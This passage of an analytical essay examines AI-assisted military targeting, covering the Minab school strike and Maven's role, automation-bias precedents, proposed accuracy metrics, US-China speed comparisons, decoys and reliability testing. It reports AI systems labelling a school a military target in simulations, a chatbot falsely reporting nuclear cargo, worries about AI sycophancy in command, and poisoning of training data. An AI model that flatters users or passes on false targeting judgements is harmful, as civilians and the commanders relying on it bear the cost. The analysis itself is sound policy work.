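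The Pentagon has been slow to explain the school strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress. That month, leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor set a date for publication, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

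#### An outdated record

The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard compound. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, published by Defense One, cites a New York Times report that a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

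American databases still listed the site as military. According to Gizmodo, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled it a target and passed the label to US Central Command, which ran the war. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw the note.

A slower process might well have made the same mistake. The record had been wrong for about nine years, and for most of that time there was no urgency. An extra hour on the eve of the war would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources other than the database. The military's civilian-harm specialists were responsible for such checks, but Central Command had cut its team of them from ten people to one. Fewer than 20 remained across the Pentagon, after a cut of about 90 per cent. None of them reviewed the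 Minab site before the strike.

#### What part AI played

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the Iran school strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) gives a similar account from former military officials.

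The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September did not dispute that the data was old. They said staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the demand for a huge opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

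These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, the software passed it on, and some of the staff who could have checked it trusted the software to do so. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI can amplify failures it did not create. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the strike a human error, probably made worse by cuts to civilian-harm staff, so that commanders and analysts remain answerable for it.

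Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but officials who blame its software may also have an interest in diverting attention from the database and the staff cuts.

Nobody has disclosed who approved the target, how long that person spent on it, or whether the screen showed the age of the record. Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used within Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Defense One describes it as an interface that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not itself recommend targets.

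### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is a bipartisan group of House members that holds hearings but does not write laws.

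The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir who might have answered them.

The military usually answers that people make the final decision to strike, and Cooper has confirmed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision at Minab too. If he is right, the strike supports the witnesses, because the safeguard was in place and failed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality"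 when people rely on the machine's output.

### The case that people and machines can check each other

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has a reasonable reply in the speech that Breaking Defense reported: "Humans alone make mistakes. Machines alone make mistakes too." He wants a team in which software processes the data and a person supplies context and legal judgement.

Terrible mistakes happened before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because military databases did not show that the embassy had moved three years earlier. The rushed Mansur strike in Baghdad was another mistake. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 attack that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American drones had followed one victim's car for about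 eight hours before the 2021 attack, so the mistake did not come from a lack of time to watch.

Software may be better than people at the task that went wrong at Minab, comparing thousands of database entries with recent satellite images. The work is dull, and people make mistakes when they are bored. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That is the best evidence for Stanley's view, although the source is anonymous and the account doesn't include how many errors the feature caught or missed.

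A less encouraging result came from targeting simulations that the evaluation company Vals AI ran with Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The model labelled a primary school in Iran a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). To know whether adding such a model would help, we would also need to know how often human analysts with the same information would label the school a military target.

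Retired generals have also defended AI in targeting. Joseph Votel, another former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours it because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, accepts AI that supports the kill chain but not AI that controls it. Maven's role at Minab was support, so Deptula's distinction does not set a standard for how good that support has to be.

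#### When a second check adds little

Two checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors. Ten wrong targets get through. If the reviewer has time to check only a quarter of the recommendations properly, 40 get through.

Now suppose the reviewer has plenty of time, but 30 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that the reviewer also relies on. The reviewer catches none of those and 16 of the other 20, so 34 wrong targets get through. More time with the same database would not reduce that number by much, but a quick check of a public map might.

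An AI system can also spot something people missed without establishing whether it should be attacked. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven spotted a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. By Shabibi's account, the men inside were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. Maven had found the vehicle, but somebody still had to establish who was in it.

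AI can also introduce errors. Torpey mentions an analyst whose chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components, and American forces then nearly boarded the ship.

In principle, staff can use the time that software saves to check its output. If software cuts the drafting of a target list from three hours to ten minutes, they could spend nearly three hours examining the list, but only if a commander reserves that time. In the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg's sources, the pace of the opening attack left none of the saved time for checking.

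### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

People under time pressure can misreport what a machine has recorded correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation found that stress and the expectation of an attack may have distorted how they read their screens.

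US Army Patriot air-defence crews trusted their automated systems too much during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the system's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust it.

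A simple rule such as "trust the computer" or "trust the crew" would have prevented only one of these disasters. With one to four minutes to decide, people fall back on what they already believe, whether they fear an attack or trust the software. Both crews had reason to hurry, since a hostile aircraft or missile could have killed them. The staff who put a fixed building on a target list for the first day of a war did not face that danger.

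### What evidence would decide the question

Exercises could settle much of the disagreement between Stanley and the witnesses. Organisers would add sites that had become schools or clinics to a list of genuine military targets. They would randomly assign reviewers 30 seconds, five minutes or half an hour per target, with or without the software's recommendation. If reviewers who saw the recommendation caught as many of the planted errors as the others, automation bias would be a minor problem at that pace. If they did worse than the others at 30 seconds but not at five minutes, they would need more time. If everyone missed the errors even in half an hour, they would need better data.

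The DASH experiments measured whether plans were valid, not whether the decisions were correct. A valid plan can still send a bomber to a former headquarters that is now a school.

Wartime records would also help if analysts read them carefully. Staff spend less time on easy targets, so short reviews could show fewer errors than long ones even if haste causes errors. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would refute this. But a rise in civilian deaths after Maven arrived would not alone show that Maven caused it, because deaths also depend on how many strikes a force carries out and how close they are to people's homes.

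A military can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI only if it knows which strikes used AI, and the records to show this may not exist. When critics asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether the strikes had involved AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Targets struck and the aims of a war

A force can also choose every target correctly and still make no progress in the war. In Vietnam, American commanders had no advancing front line to measure, so they counted enemy dead. General William Westmoreland hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Officers whose careers depended on the count had a reason to inflate it and to include dead civilians, consistent with Goodhart's law. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the American generals who had commanded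 there and reported in *The War Managers* (1977) that 61 per cent said units had often inflated the count, and only 2 per cent considered it a valid measure of progress.

Even an honest count of enemy dead would have misled the Americans, because North Vietnam could draft new soldiers every year and its forces could limit their losses by choosing when to fight. The count was a better measure of American effort than of the enemy's ability or will to continue.

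Critics see a similar gap in the Iran campaign. Klare reports that in April the White House gave a partial breakdown of the targets struck, with over 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in industry. This breakdown is more informative than a single total, but it does not show how many missiles Iran could still launch or whether its leaders were more willing to accept American terms. Defense One cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. RUSI likewise warns against letting tactical impact replace strategy.

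Military officials argue that the pace mattered because, by selecting and reselecting targets quickly, American forces could disable Iranian units and keep them from recovering. Testing this would require comparing how long Iran took to replace a destroyed radar or launcher with how long American forces took to find and hit the replacement. A count of strikes is not enough, because if Iran repaired the same radar three times and American aircraft bombed it three times, the count would rise by three while Iran's air defences stayed much the same.

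### Measures to report beside speed

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) recommends metrics for decision quality but does not say how to calculate them. Five metrics would cover most of the problems at Minab and in the experiments.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-target rate | strikes where the target was not what the approver believed ÷ strikes investigated | investigators look only at strikes that draw complaints |
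| Share refused | recommendations that reviewers reject ÷ recommendations they review | the software sends more obvious junk |
| Age of data | time since someone last confirmed what the target is | a clerk re-saves an old record and resets its date |
| Review time | time each reviewer spends examining a target | a file stays open while the reviewer does something else |
| Calibration | how often targets prove correct, compared with the confidence stated beforehand | the stated confidence answers a different question |

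A strike should count as wrong when the target was not what the approver believed it to be. Both missiles at Minab seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen, so a measure of how close weapons land to their aim point would record two successes. Someone outside the unit should pick the strikes to investigate at random, since a unit has little reason to look for its own mistakes. The number of wrong strikes matters as well as the rate. If a force goes from 100 targets a day to 1,000 and its wrong-target rate falls from 2 per cent to 1, it hits ten wrong targets a day instead of two.

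A low refusal rate, such as one recommendation in 500, may mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking. Planting errors among the recommendations would show whether reviewers are still checking, but a quota for refusals would not, because staff could meet it by rejecting the easiest cases.

Averages can hide the old records and short reviews that matter. If 999 records are a day old and one is nine years old, the average age is only about four days. Reports should therefore give the age of the oldest record among the approved targets and the share of approvals that took less than, say, a minute. They should give these figures separately for fleeting and fixed targets, because a one-minute review is fine for an incoming missile but may be too short for a fixed target.

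Calibration measures how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the software assigns 95 per cent confidence to each of 200 target identifications, about 190 should prove correct. If only 160 do, its accuracy is 80 per cent, and officers who rely on the stated figure will check too little. Officers also need to know what the figure refers to. A model can correctly assign 99 per cent confidence to the claim that an image shows a building, yet have no information about whether soldiers or children are inside.

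## Comparing your own speed with a rival's

A force can claim to be faster than a rival only if someone has timed both. Nearly all the American figures compare American forces with their own past performance or with people working without software. With Maven, 20 people in the US Army can do work that took 2,000 in 2003, but a Chinese headquarters may have improved just as much. The US Navy hopes to outpace its adversaries but has published no figures for any adversary's speed.

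### What a fair comparison needs

An analyst would have to time both forces on the same cycle, at the same task and under the same conditions.

American and Chinese figures often describe different cycles. The Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release, while many Chinese military contracts give suppliers three to six months from signing to finish a project. These periods start at different events, so comparing them doesn't show which country is ahead.

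The tasks differ too. Many of the American targets in Iran were buildings and air-defence sites, whereas in a war over Taiwan the Chinese navy would have to find moving ships. A ship sailing at 30 knots may be 15 nautical miles from where a satellite detected it half an hour earlier.

Comparing two forces' decision speeds without accounting for jamming and deception can give the wrong result. Suppose one force sends drone video to a distant headquarters, where software helps staff approve a strike in 3 minutes. Its opponent lets a local commander decide, which takes 8 minutes. On a test range, the first force is more than twice as fast. But if jamming cuts its link to headquarters for half an hour, it needs 33 minutes, while the opponent still needs 8.

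The analyst also needs both error rates. If half of the local commander's strikes hit the wrong target, 8 minutes per strike becomes 16 minutes per correct strike.

### What outsiders can learn about a rival

No rival will hand over its timestamps, so analysts piece together an estimate from other evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | what a force wants, and by when | the force may never receive the product or use it |
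| Doctrine | how officers think they should fight | practice may lag years behind |
| Exercises | how long some tasks take | organisers may rehearse or script them |
| Published research | what a laboratory has tried | authors want funding, and nobody is jamming the laboratory |
| Combat | real times against a resisting enemy | the next war may involve a different task or opponent |
| Intelligence | times taken from intercepted orders and reports | the rival may plant false signals, and the public cannot check the result |

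The combat row is empty for China because its forces have not fought a war in more than four decades. Most of the public evidence is what Chinese institutions chose to publish. They may exaggerate to deter an enemy or impress a superior, and they may hide their best work.

Readers abroad introduce further mistakes. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, a technology company named in the report, fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) traced the story to a paper in a Chinese journal and concluded that the paper showed no link between Baidu and the military.

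### Speed in Chinese military writing

Officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe its modernisation in three overlapping phases. Mechanization brought in modern machinery, informatization adds networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. Intelligentized warfare is roughly war in which AI helps to sense, decide and strike, though Chinese definitions are deliberately vague.

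Chinese theorists value speed for much the same reasons as Americans do, and they use some American terms to explain why. Friedman (2023), in *Finding the Right Model*, treats the PLA's use of the OODA loop as important to understanding how it organises for information warfare. The Strategist's *China military watch* quotes a Chinese military writer named Tang, who divides combat into detection, judgement, decision and action. Tang argues that whoever completes this cycle fastest can "strip the enemy of reaction time". CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that Chinese writers expect AI to accelerate the whole loop, and that some think it will increase the advantage of moving first. The theorists described in CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* hope that "better and faster decisions" will let Chinese leaders dominate opposing commanders psychologically,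 an aim close to Boyd's.

These writings show that many Chinese officers want to be fast. But they contain ambitions and theories, which are little evidence of how quickly Chinese units act.

### What the PLA tries to buy

The best public evidence of how China is acting on these ambitions comes from its military procurement. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

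The PLA wanted software to combine data from many sensors, recognise targets, forecast political events and support commanders' decisions. One request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" with "low response latency", but Probasco and colleagues quote no figure for the latency. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing damage. Even if every product worked, the total time would still depend on choosing weapons and getting approval, which can be the slowest part of the kill chain.

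Budgets were mostly small, and many requests set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of wide experimentation and quick prototyping. The short deadlines and small budgets are decent evidence that the PLA is trying to shorten its adaptation cycle. But many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new firms, and a deadline in a request isn't evidence that anyone delivered on time.

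Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the requests whether suppliers produced anything workable, whether units adopted it or how well it performed, and that classified purchases are missing. The requests are also no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check the interpretation of any one of them. A request for a faster tool may even be a sign that an army is slow, since armies tend to request what they lack.

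### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

Reuters (2025) reported in October that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China said they had used DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said military planners would have needed 48 hours. The claim has spread widely, but Reuters could not verify it.

The software's apparent 3,600-fold speed advantage over people is in writing scenarios, not planning. Accounts of the university's own announcement, made that May, describe this task, and Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) names it correctly in its headline. A scenario sets up a simulation by specifying the terrain, the forces on each side, their positions and the events that will occur. Someone, or another program, must then work out how to respond, and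 the 48 seconds taken to write 10,000 scenarios do not include that work.

The human baseline is also doubtful, so no one should plan around the speed advantage calculated from it. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) says commanders take up to 48 hours to work through all 10,000 scenarios, which would make the software 3,600 times faster. At that rate, commanders would have to finish one scenario every 17 seconds for two days without sleep. The summary in gmt8press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) could equally mean that a commander takes 48 hours to arrange a single scenario, which would make the software 36 million times faster.

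The team, led by Professor Fu Yanfang, listed "battlefield validation" among its future work. No account gives the share of scenarios that were realistic or how much they differed from one another. A program can make thousands of variants by moving one tank company a kilometre at a time. The tool may still be useful, because officers who train on many situations are harder to surprise. The American DASH experiments are much better evidence about planning speed, because people and software worked on the same problems and judges checked the results.

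### Chinese doubts about data and command

Chinese specialists often rate their country's military AI lower than foreign headlines suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Most of the specialists who wrote them thought the United States was ahead. They worried that AI systems were unreliable and hard to explain, that testing was too weak, and that adversaries could corrupt training data.

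Specialists at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China has no recent combat data and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of war, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes how the PLA uses AI wargames and predictive models to make up for its lack of combat experience. If those models learn from unrealistic exercises, commanders will use them to rehearse quickly for conditions unlike those of a real war.

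These articles are useful because their authors were writing for one another. But they date from before or around the release of ChatGPT, so their remarks on what AI can do are out of date. Their complaints about paper records and staged exercises may be less dated. Bresnick also warns that censorship could have removed the harshest criticism, and some authors may not have known about secret projects.

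Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched articles in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. In 2018 the newspaper ran 45 articles insisting that a human commander must make the final decision when forces use AI, and in 2025 it ran 153. Much of the increase reflects more writing about AI and command overall, which roughly tripled, but the position has not softened. If Chinese units follow it, human approval is part of their decision time, as it is for American units.

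By August 2026, purges had left only China's leader, Xi Jinping, and a career discipline inspector on the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA. Acting officers held many senior posts. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suggests that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from benefiting much from such software. An officer who receives a recommendation in seconds but then waits two hours for a superior's permission saves little time.

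Fear also corrupts data, because an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a reason to report that his unit is ready when it isn't. Software that plans with those reports will use false information. Lim found that PLA Daily writers discuss bad training data in detail and also mention fabricated reports, but never connect political pressure to the quality of military AI. He adds that systems fed by radar or cameras are much less exposed to this problem than systems fed by readiness reports. China could therefore have quick and accurate ship-tracking software alongside campaign-planning software that produces misleading results.

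AI models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. A PLA Daily article in June 2026 called this a "severe threat" to command decisions, as reported in Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. Such models are poorly suited to an officer corps that is afraid of bad news.

### No published figure for China

Probasco and colleagues, Lim, and Reuters do not report how long any Chinese engagement, adaptation or adoption cycle takes. American intelligence agencies may have an estimate, and someone may have published one, but none of these three sources cites one.

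Analysts sometimes compare AI models instead, because public tests exist for them. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that China has capable models, but weak evidence about military speed, because the forces still have to integrate, test and deploy them. Elbaum calls access to leading models necessary but not sufficient for an advantage.

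In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the PLA theorists Rong and Hu (2025) warn their own side that it is easy to overestimate what an adversary can do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with people, because nobody has practical experience of it in war. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so he knows how much a model of an opponent depends on assumptions. American planners who read reports of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds could also overestimate a rival, which can affect how much risk they accept in their own systems.

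### When a deadline decides the outcome

Even if an analyst obtained a rival's cycle time, whether the difference in speed mattered would depend on the task. In missile defence it may not matter at all, because once a missile is in the air, the defender has to respond within its flight time, however long the attacker took to decide.

In an invented example, a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The ship's interceptors fly at 900 metres per second, must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship, and succeed 70 per cent of the time. After each shot, the crew needs 10 seconds to see whether it missed and fire again.

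| Seconds from detection to first launch | Shots available | Chance of stopping the missile |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | 4 | 99% |
| 14–45 | 3 | 97% |
| 46–68 | 2 | 91% |
| 69–86 | 1 | 70% |
| 87 or more | 0 | 0% |

Cutting the delay from 90 seconds to 80 raises the crew's chance of survival from zero to 70 per cent. Cutting it from 40 seconds to 20 does not change their chance of survival, and a further cut to 10 adds about two percentage points. At these shorter delays, a better interceptor would help more than a faster decision. Three shots with an 85 per cent success rate each would stop the missile 99.7 per cent of the time.

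The attacker can move these thresholds by firing more missiles at once. If 20 missiles arrive together and one officer takes 10 seconds over each, the officer will have dealt with only eight by the 86-second limit, so the defender needs speed that would be unnecessary against a single missile.

British air defence in the Second World War had a similar deadline, because fighters had to climb and reach the bombers before the bombers reached their targets. Goldman and Grossman describe the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule for plotting an interception course. It saved several minutes, and about 90 per cent of interceptions succeeded when controllers knew the bombers' altitude. Altitude mattered because a quickly plotted course is of little use if the fighters arrive 2,000 metres too low.

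Deadlines are often easier to observe than a rival's decision-making. Satellites and drones can record how long a mobile launcher stays put after firing. If most stay for at least 15 minutes, a force that can strike within 12 will catch most of them, and cutting that time to 6 will add only the few that leave between 6 and 12 minutes after firing. The opponent will probably respond by moving its launchers sooner, so the force has to keep measuring how long they stay.

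### Ukraine's contest of countermeasures

Relative speed matters much more when two sides keep countering each other's methods. Stuart Wagner, the Navy's data chief, said the cycle of measure and countermeasure in Ukraine takes under 24 hours. According to Breaking Defense, the response to a new tactic or technique is usually an overnight software update.

A simple model shows why this would reward the faster side. Suppose each side's change works fully until the other counters it. Then:

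*share of time ahead = rival's response time ÷ (own response time + rival's response time)*

If both sides need 24 hours to respond, each is ahead half the time. If Ukraine cuts its response time to 12 hours while Russia still needs 24, Ukraine is ahead two-thirds of the time. At 6 hours it is ahead 80 per cent of the time, and at one hour 96 per cent. Each time Ukraine halves its response time, it gains less than it did from the previous halving.

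Wagner's figure is an official's remark, and he did not explain from what point he measured the time or whether a day is typical or the fastest case. Some countermeasures take longer. Russia regained its advantage with fibre-optic drones only in the year after Ukraine introduced image tracking. Counting updates can also mislead, because a slow change that nobody can jam, such as the fibre-optic cable, may be more useful than a month of overnight patches that each work for a day.

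In February 2026 John Phelan, then US secretary of the Navy, attributed Ukraine's success at sea to moving, adapting and innovating faster, according to *West 2026* (Fabey, 2026). He also credited uncrewed vessels, electronic warfare and creative tactics. Russia's navy might have done badly against those even if Ukraine had updated them half as often.

### Long campaigns

In a long war, limited supplies can cancel most of the benefit of quick targeting. For example, a force with 6,000 long-range missiles and factories that make 10 a day would run out in about three weeks if its staff prepared 300 strikes a day. If AI doubled that to 600, the force would run out in about ten days. After that, it could make only 10 strikes a day, with or without AI.

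Firing everything in ten days could still be the right choice if it destroys an invasion fleet before it lands, or hits air defences faster than crews can repair them. But if the opponent survives, the faster force has only run out sooner. From then on, staff have all day to choose 10 targets, so the force would gain more from choosing them well than from choosing them faster.

Political decisions can take longer than military planning. If a government needs two days to decide whether to allow attacks on an enemy's ports, and planning starts only after that, cutting the planning time from six hours to six minutes shortens the total wait by about a tenth. Staff could also plan while ministers argue, and then faster planning might save no time.

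### Deceiving a fast force

An opponent that cannot match a force's speed can try to get that force to act quickly on false information. Suppose an army hides 20 real missile launchers among 80 decoys. The attacker has 34 missiles and can choose between two procedures.

If it strikes after a one-minute look, it recognises every real launcher but mistakes 48 of the decoys for launchers. That leaves 68 apparent targets and enough missiles for only half of them, so it destroys about 10 launchers. If it looks for ten minutes, from several angles and with different sensors, it mistakes only 8 decoys. It then has 28 apparent targets, destroys all 20 launchers and has 6 missiles left.

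If half of the launchers drive away during the ten-minute wait, the careful attacker also destroys only 10, though it still saves missiles. The decoys therefore help the defender either by drawing fire or by making the attacker slow down. Measuring cycle time on a range without decoys would reveal neither effect.

Both sides are preparing for deception. The Chinese experts Bresnick studied feared that false targets and camouflage would fool China's sensors, and the PLA has asked industry for software that can see through camouflage. Probasco and colleagues urge the United States to invest in deception against Chinese surveillance. According to CNA, Chinese writers expect armies to attack each other's data, algorithms and computers to change what the enemy perceives.

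Corrupted data can do more lasting damage than a decoy because the system learns from it. Goldman and Grossman imagine one side "poisoning" the data behind its opponent's intelligence software and hiding malicious code in the opponent's computers, ready for use in war. A quick adaptation cycle can make poisoning easier. If an enemy broadcasts a fake radar signal from civilian ships for a week, a force that retrains its software every night may teach all its aircraft that the signal is harmless. The enemy could then turn on a real missile radar with the same signal. A force that updates monthly might avoid this mistake, but it would also adapt more slowly to real changes. The remedy is to check where new data came from before training on it and to keep the old version ready to restore, though both steps lengthen the cycle.

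### Comparing more than speed

Goldman and Grossman want the Pentagon to pursue "analytic superiority" instead of racing for the newest AI. By this they mean an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and using them, while stopping the adversary from doing the same. They criticize Hegseth's January memorandum for treating competition as a race for the most powerful model. They argue that a good-enough model inside a working weapon is worth more than a better one in a laboratory.

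This is a better goal than speed alone because it includes what each side does to the other. It also directs attention to bad data and unfinished integration, which a cycle time can hide. But it has no unit, and assessing it would take even more knowledge of the rival than timing the rival's decisions would. Goldman and Grossman end with a thought experiment but do not say which side would win. One side uses the latest models for command and logistics in a distant war, while the other puts small models on networked mobile phones to overwhelm it in the first 24 hours.

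*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes a different standard for contests over what people believe, in which a decision's value depends on both its speed and whether the decision-makers' understanding has kept up with events. Machines would watch the situation continuously and act within limits set by people, who would also make the decisions to use force. The standard can be applied to ordinary targeting as well. A 20-minute decision cycle is fast enough against units that move every two hours, but even a 5-minute cycle is too slow against units that move every two minutes. Staff could check whether a force is keeping up by recording how often the commander's understanding of the situation was still accurate when the force acted.

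Exercises can compare decision quality directly, and the availability of Chinese models makes this easier. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. An American opposing force could run them on the same problems as the American software, with jamming, decoys and false reports on both sides. This would test the models but not Chinese data, networks or habits of command. Because the Chinese approval time is unknown, organisers could try several values, from one minute to two hours. If the American side did better at every value, not knowing the true one would matter little. But if it did better only when Chinese approval took longer than 12 minutes, intelligence officers would know to find out whether it does.

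## How much testing a system needs before use, and what waiting costs

Testing delays a system that might help, but skipping tests leaves a force with less evidence of reliability, meaning test and field results that show how often a system fails under stated conditions and how certain that estimate is. In January Hegseth told officials to treat slowness as the greater risk. Whether he is right depends on what the system does, and a programme office can check whether he is right about a given system with fairly simple arithmetic.

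### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers show drone-spotting software a series of recordings and it identifies every one correctly. A short run of successes may be luck. If the software fails in a share *p* of all cases, it passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly run enough trials to bring the chance of such luck down to 5 per cent:

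*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, they set *p* at 0.01. The formula gives −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so they need 299 trials. For a rate below 0.1 per cent it gives 2,994.2, so they need 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials a day over 30 days | Trials needed if the plan allows one failure |
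|---|---|---|---|
| fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 1 | 46 |
| less than 5% | 59 | 2 | 93 |
| less than 1% | 299 | 10 | 473 |
| less than 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 | 4,742 |

Hegseth allows 30 days for bringing in a newly released model, which is the period used in the table. Ten trials a day is easy for software that analyses recordings, and 100 is possible if someone has prepared the cases beforehand. If an expert needs ten minutes to grade each answer, grading 2,995 answers takes about 500 hours, or roughly a month's work for three people. Interceptor missiles are harder to test at these rates because each live trial uses one up.

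A system that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. If a company submits 20 such systems, about one will pass, so testers need to know about earlier attempts. A better system, with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they run 473 trials, but they have to choose that plan before they start, because adding trials only after a failure gives bad systems a second chance to pass.

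The trials must also be independent. In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, two companies each produced 6,000 solutions, but these covered only about 20 problems. Software that ignores clouds, for example, could make the same mistake in every solution to a problem, so the experiment is closer to 20 trials than to 6,000. Twenty trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 14 per cent.

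### Why real conditions are harder

The formula holds only if the trials resemble actual use. If a system passes 299 trials on daylight recordings from a desert, that is little evidence of how it will perform in snow at night. To make the 1 per cent claim separately for clear days, cloudy days, clear nights and cloudy nights, testers need four sets of 299 trials, or 1,196 in total. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security, defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions". A reliable system may still lack robustness, which the memorandum defines as keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.

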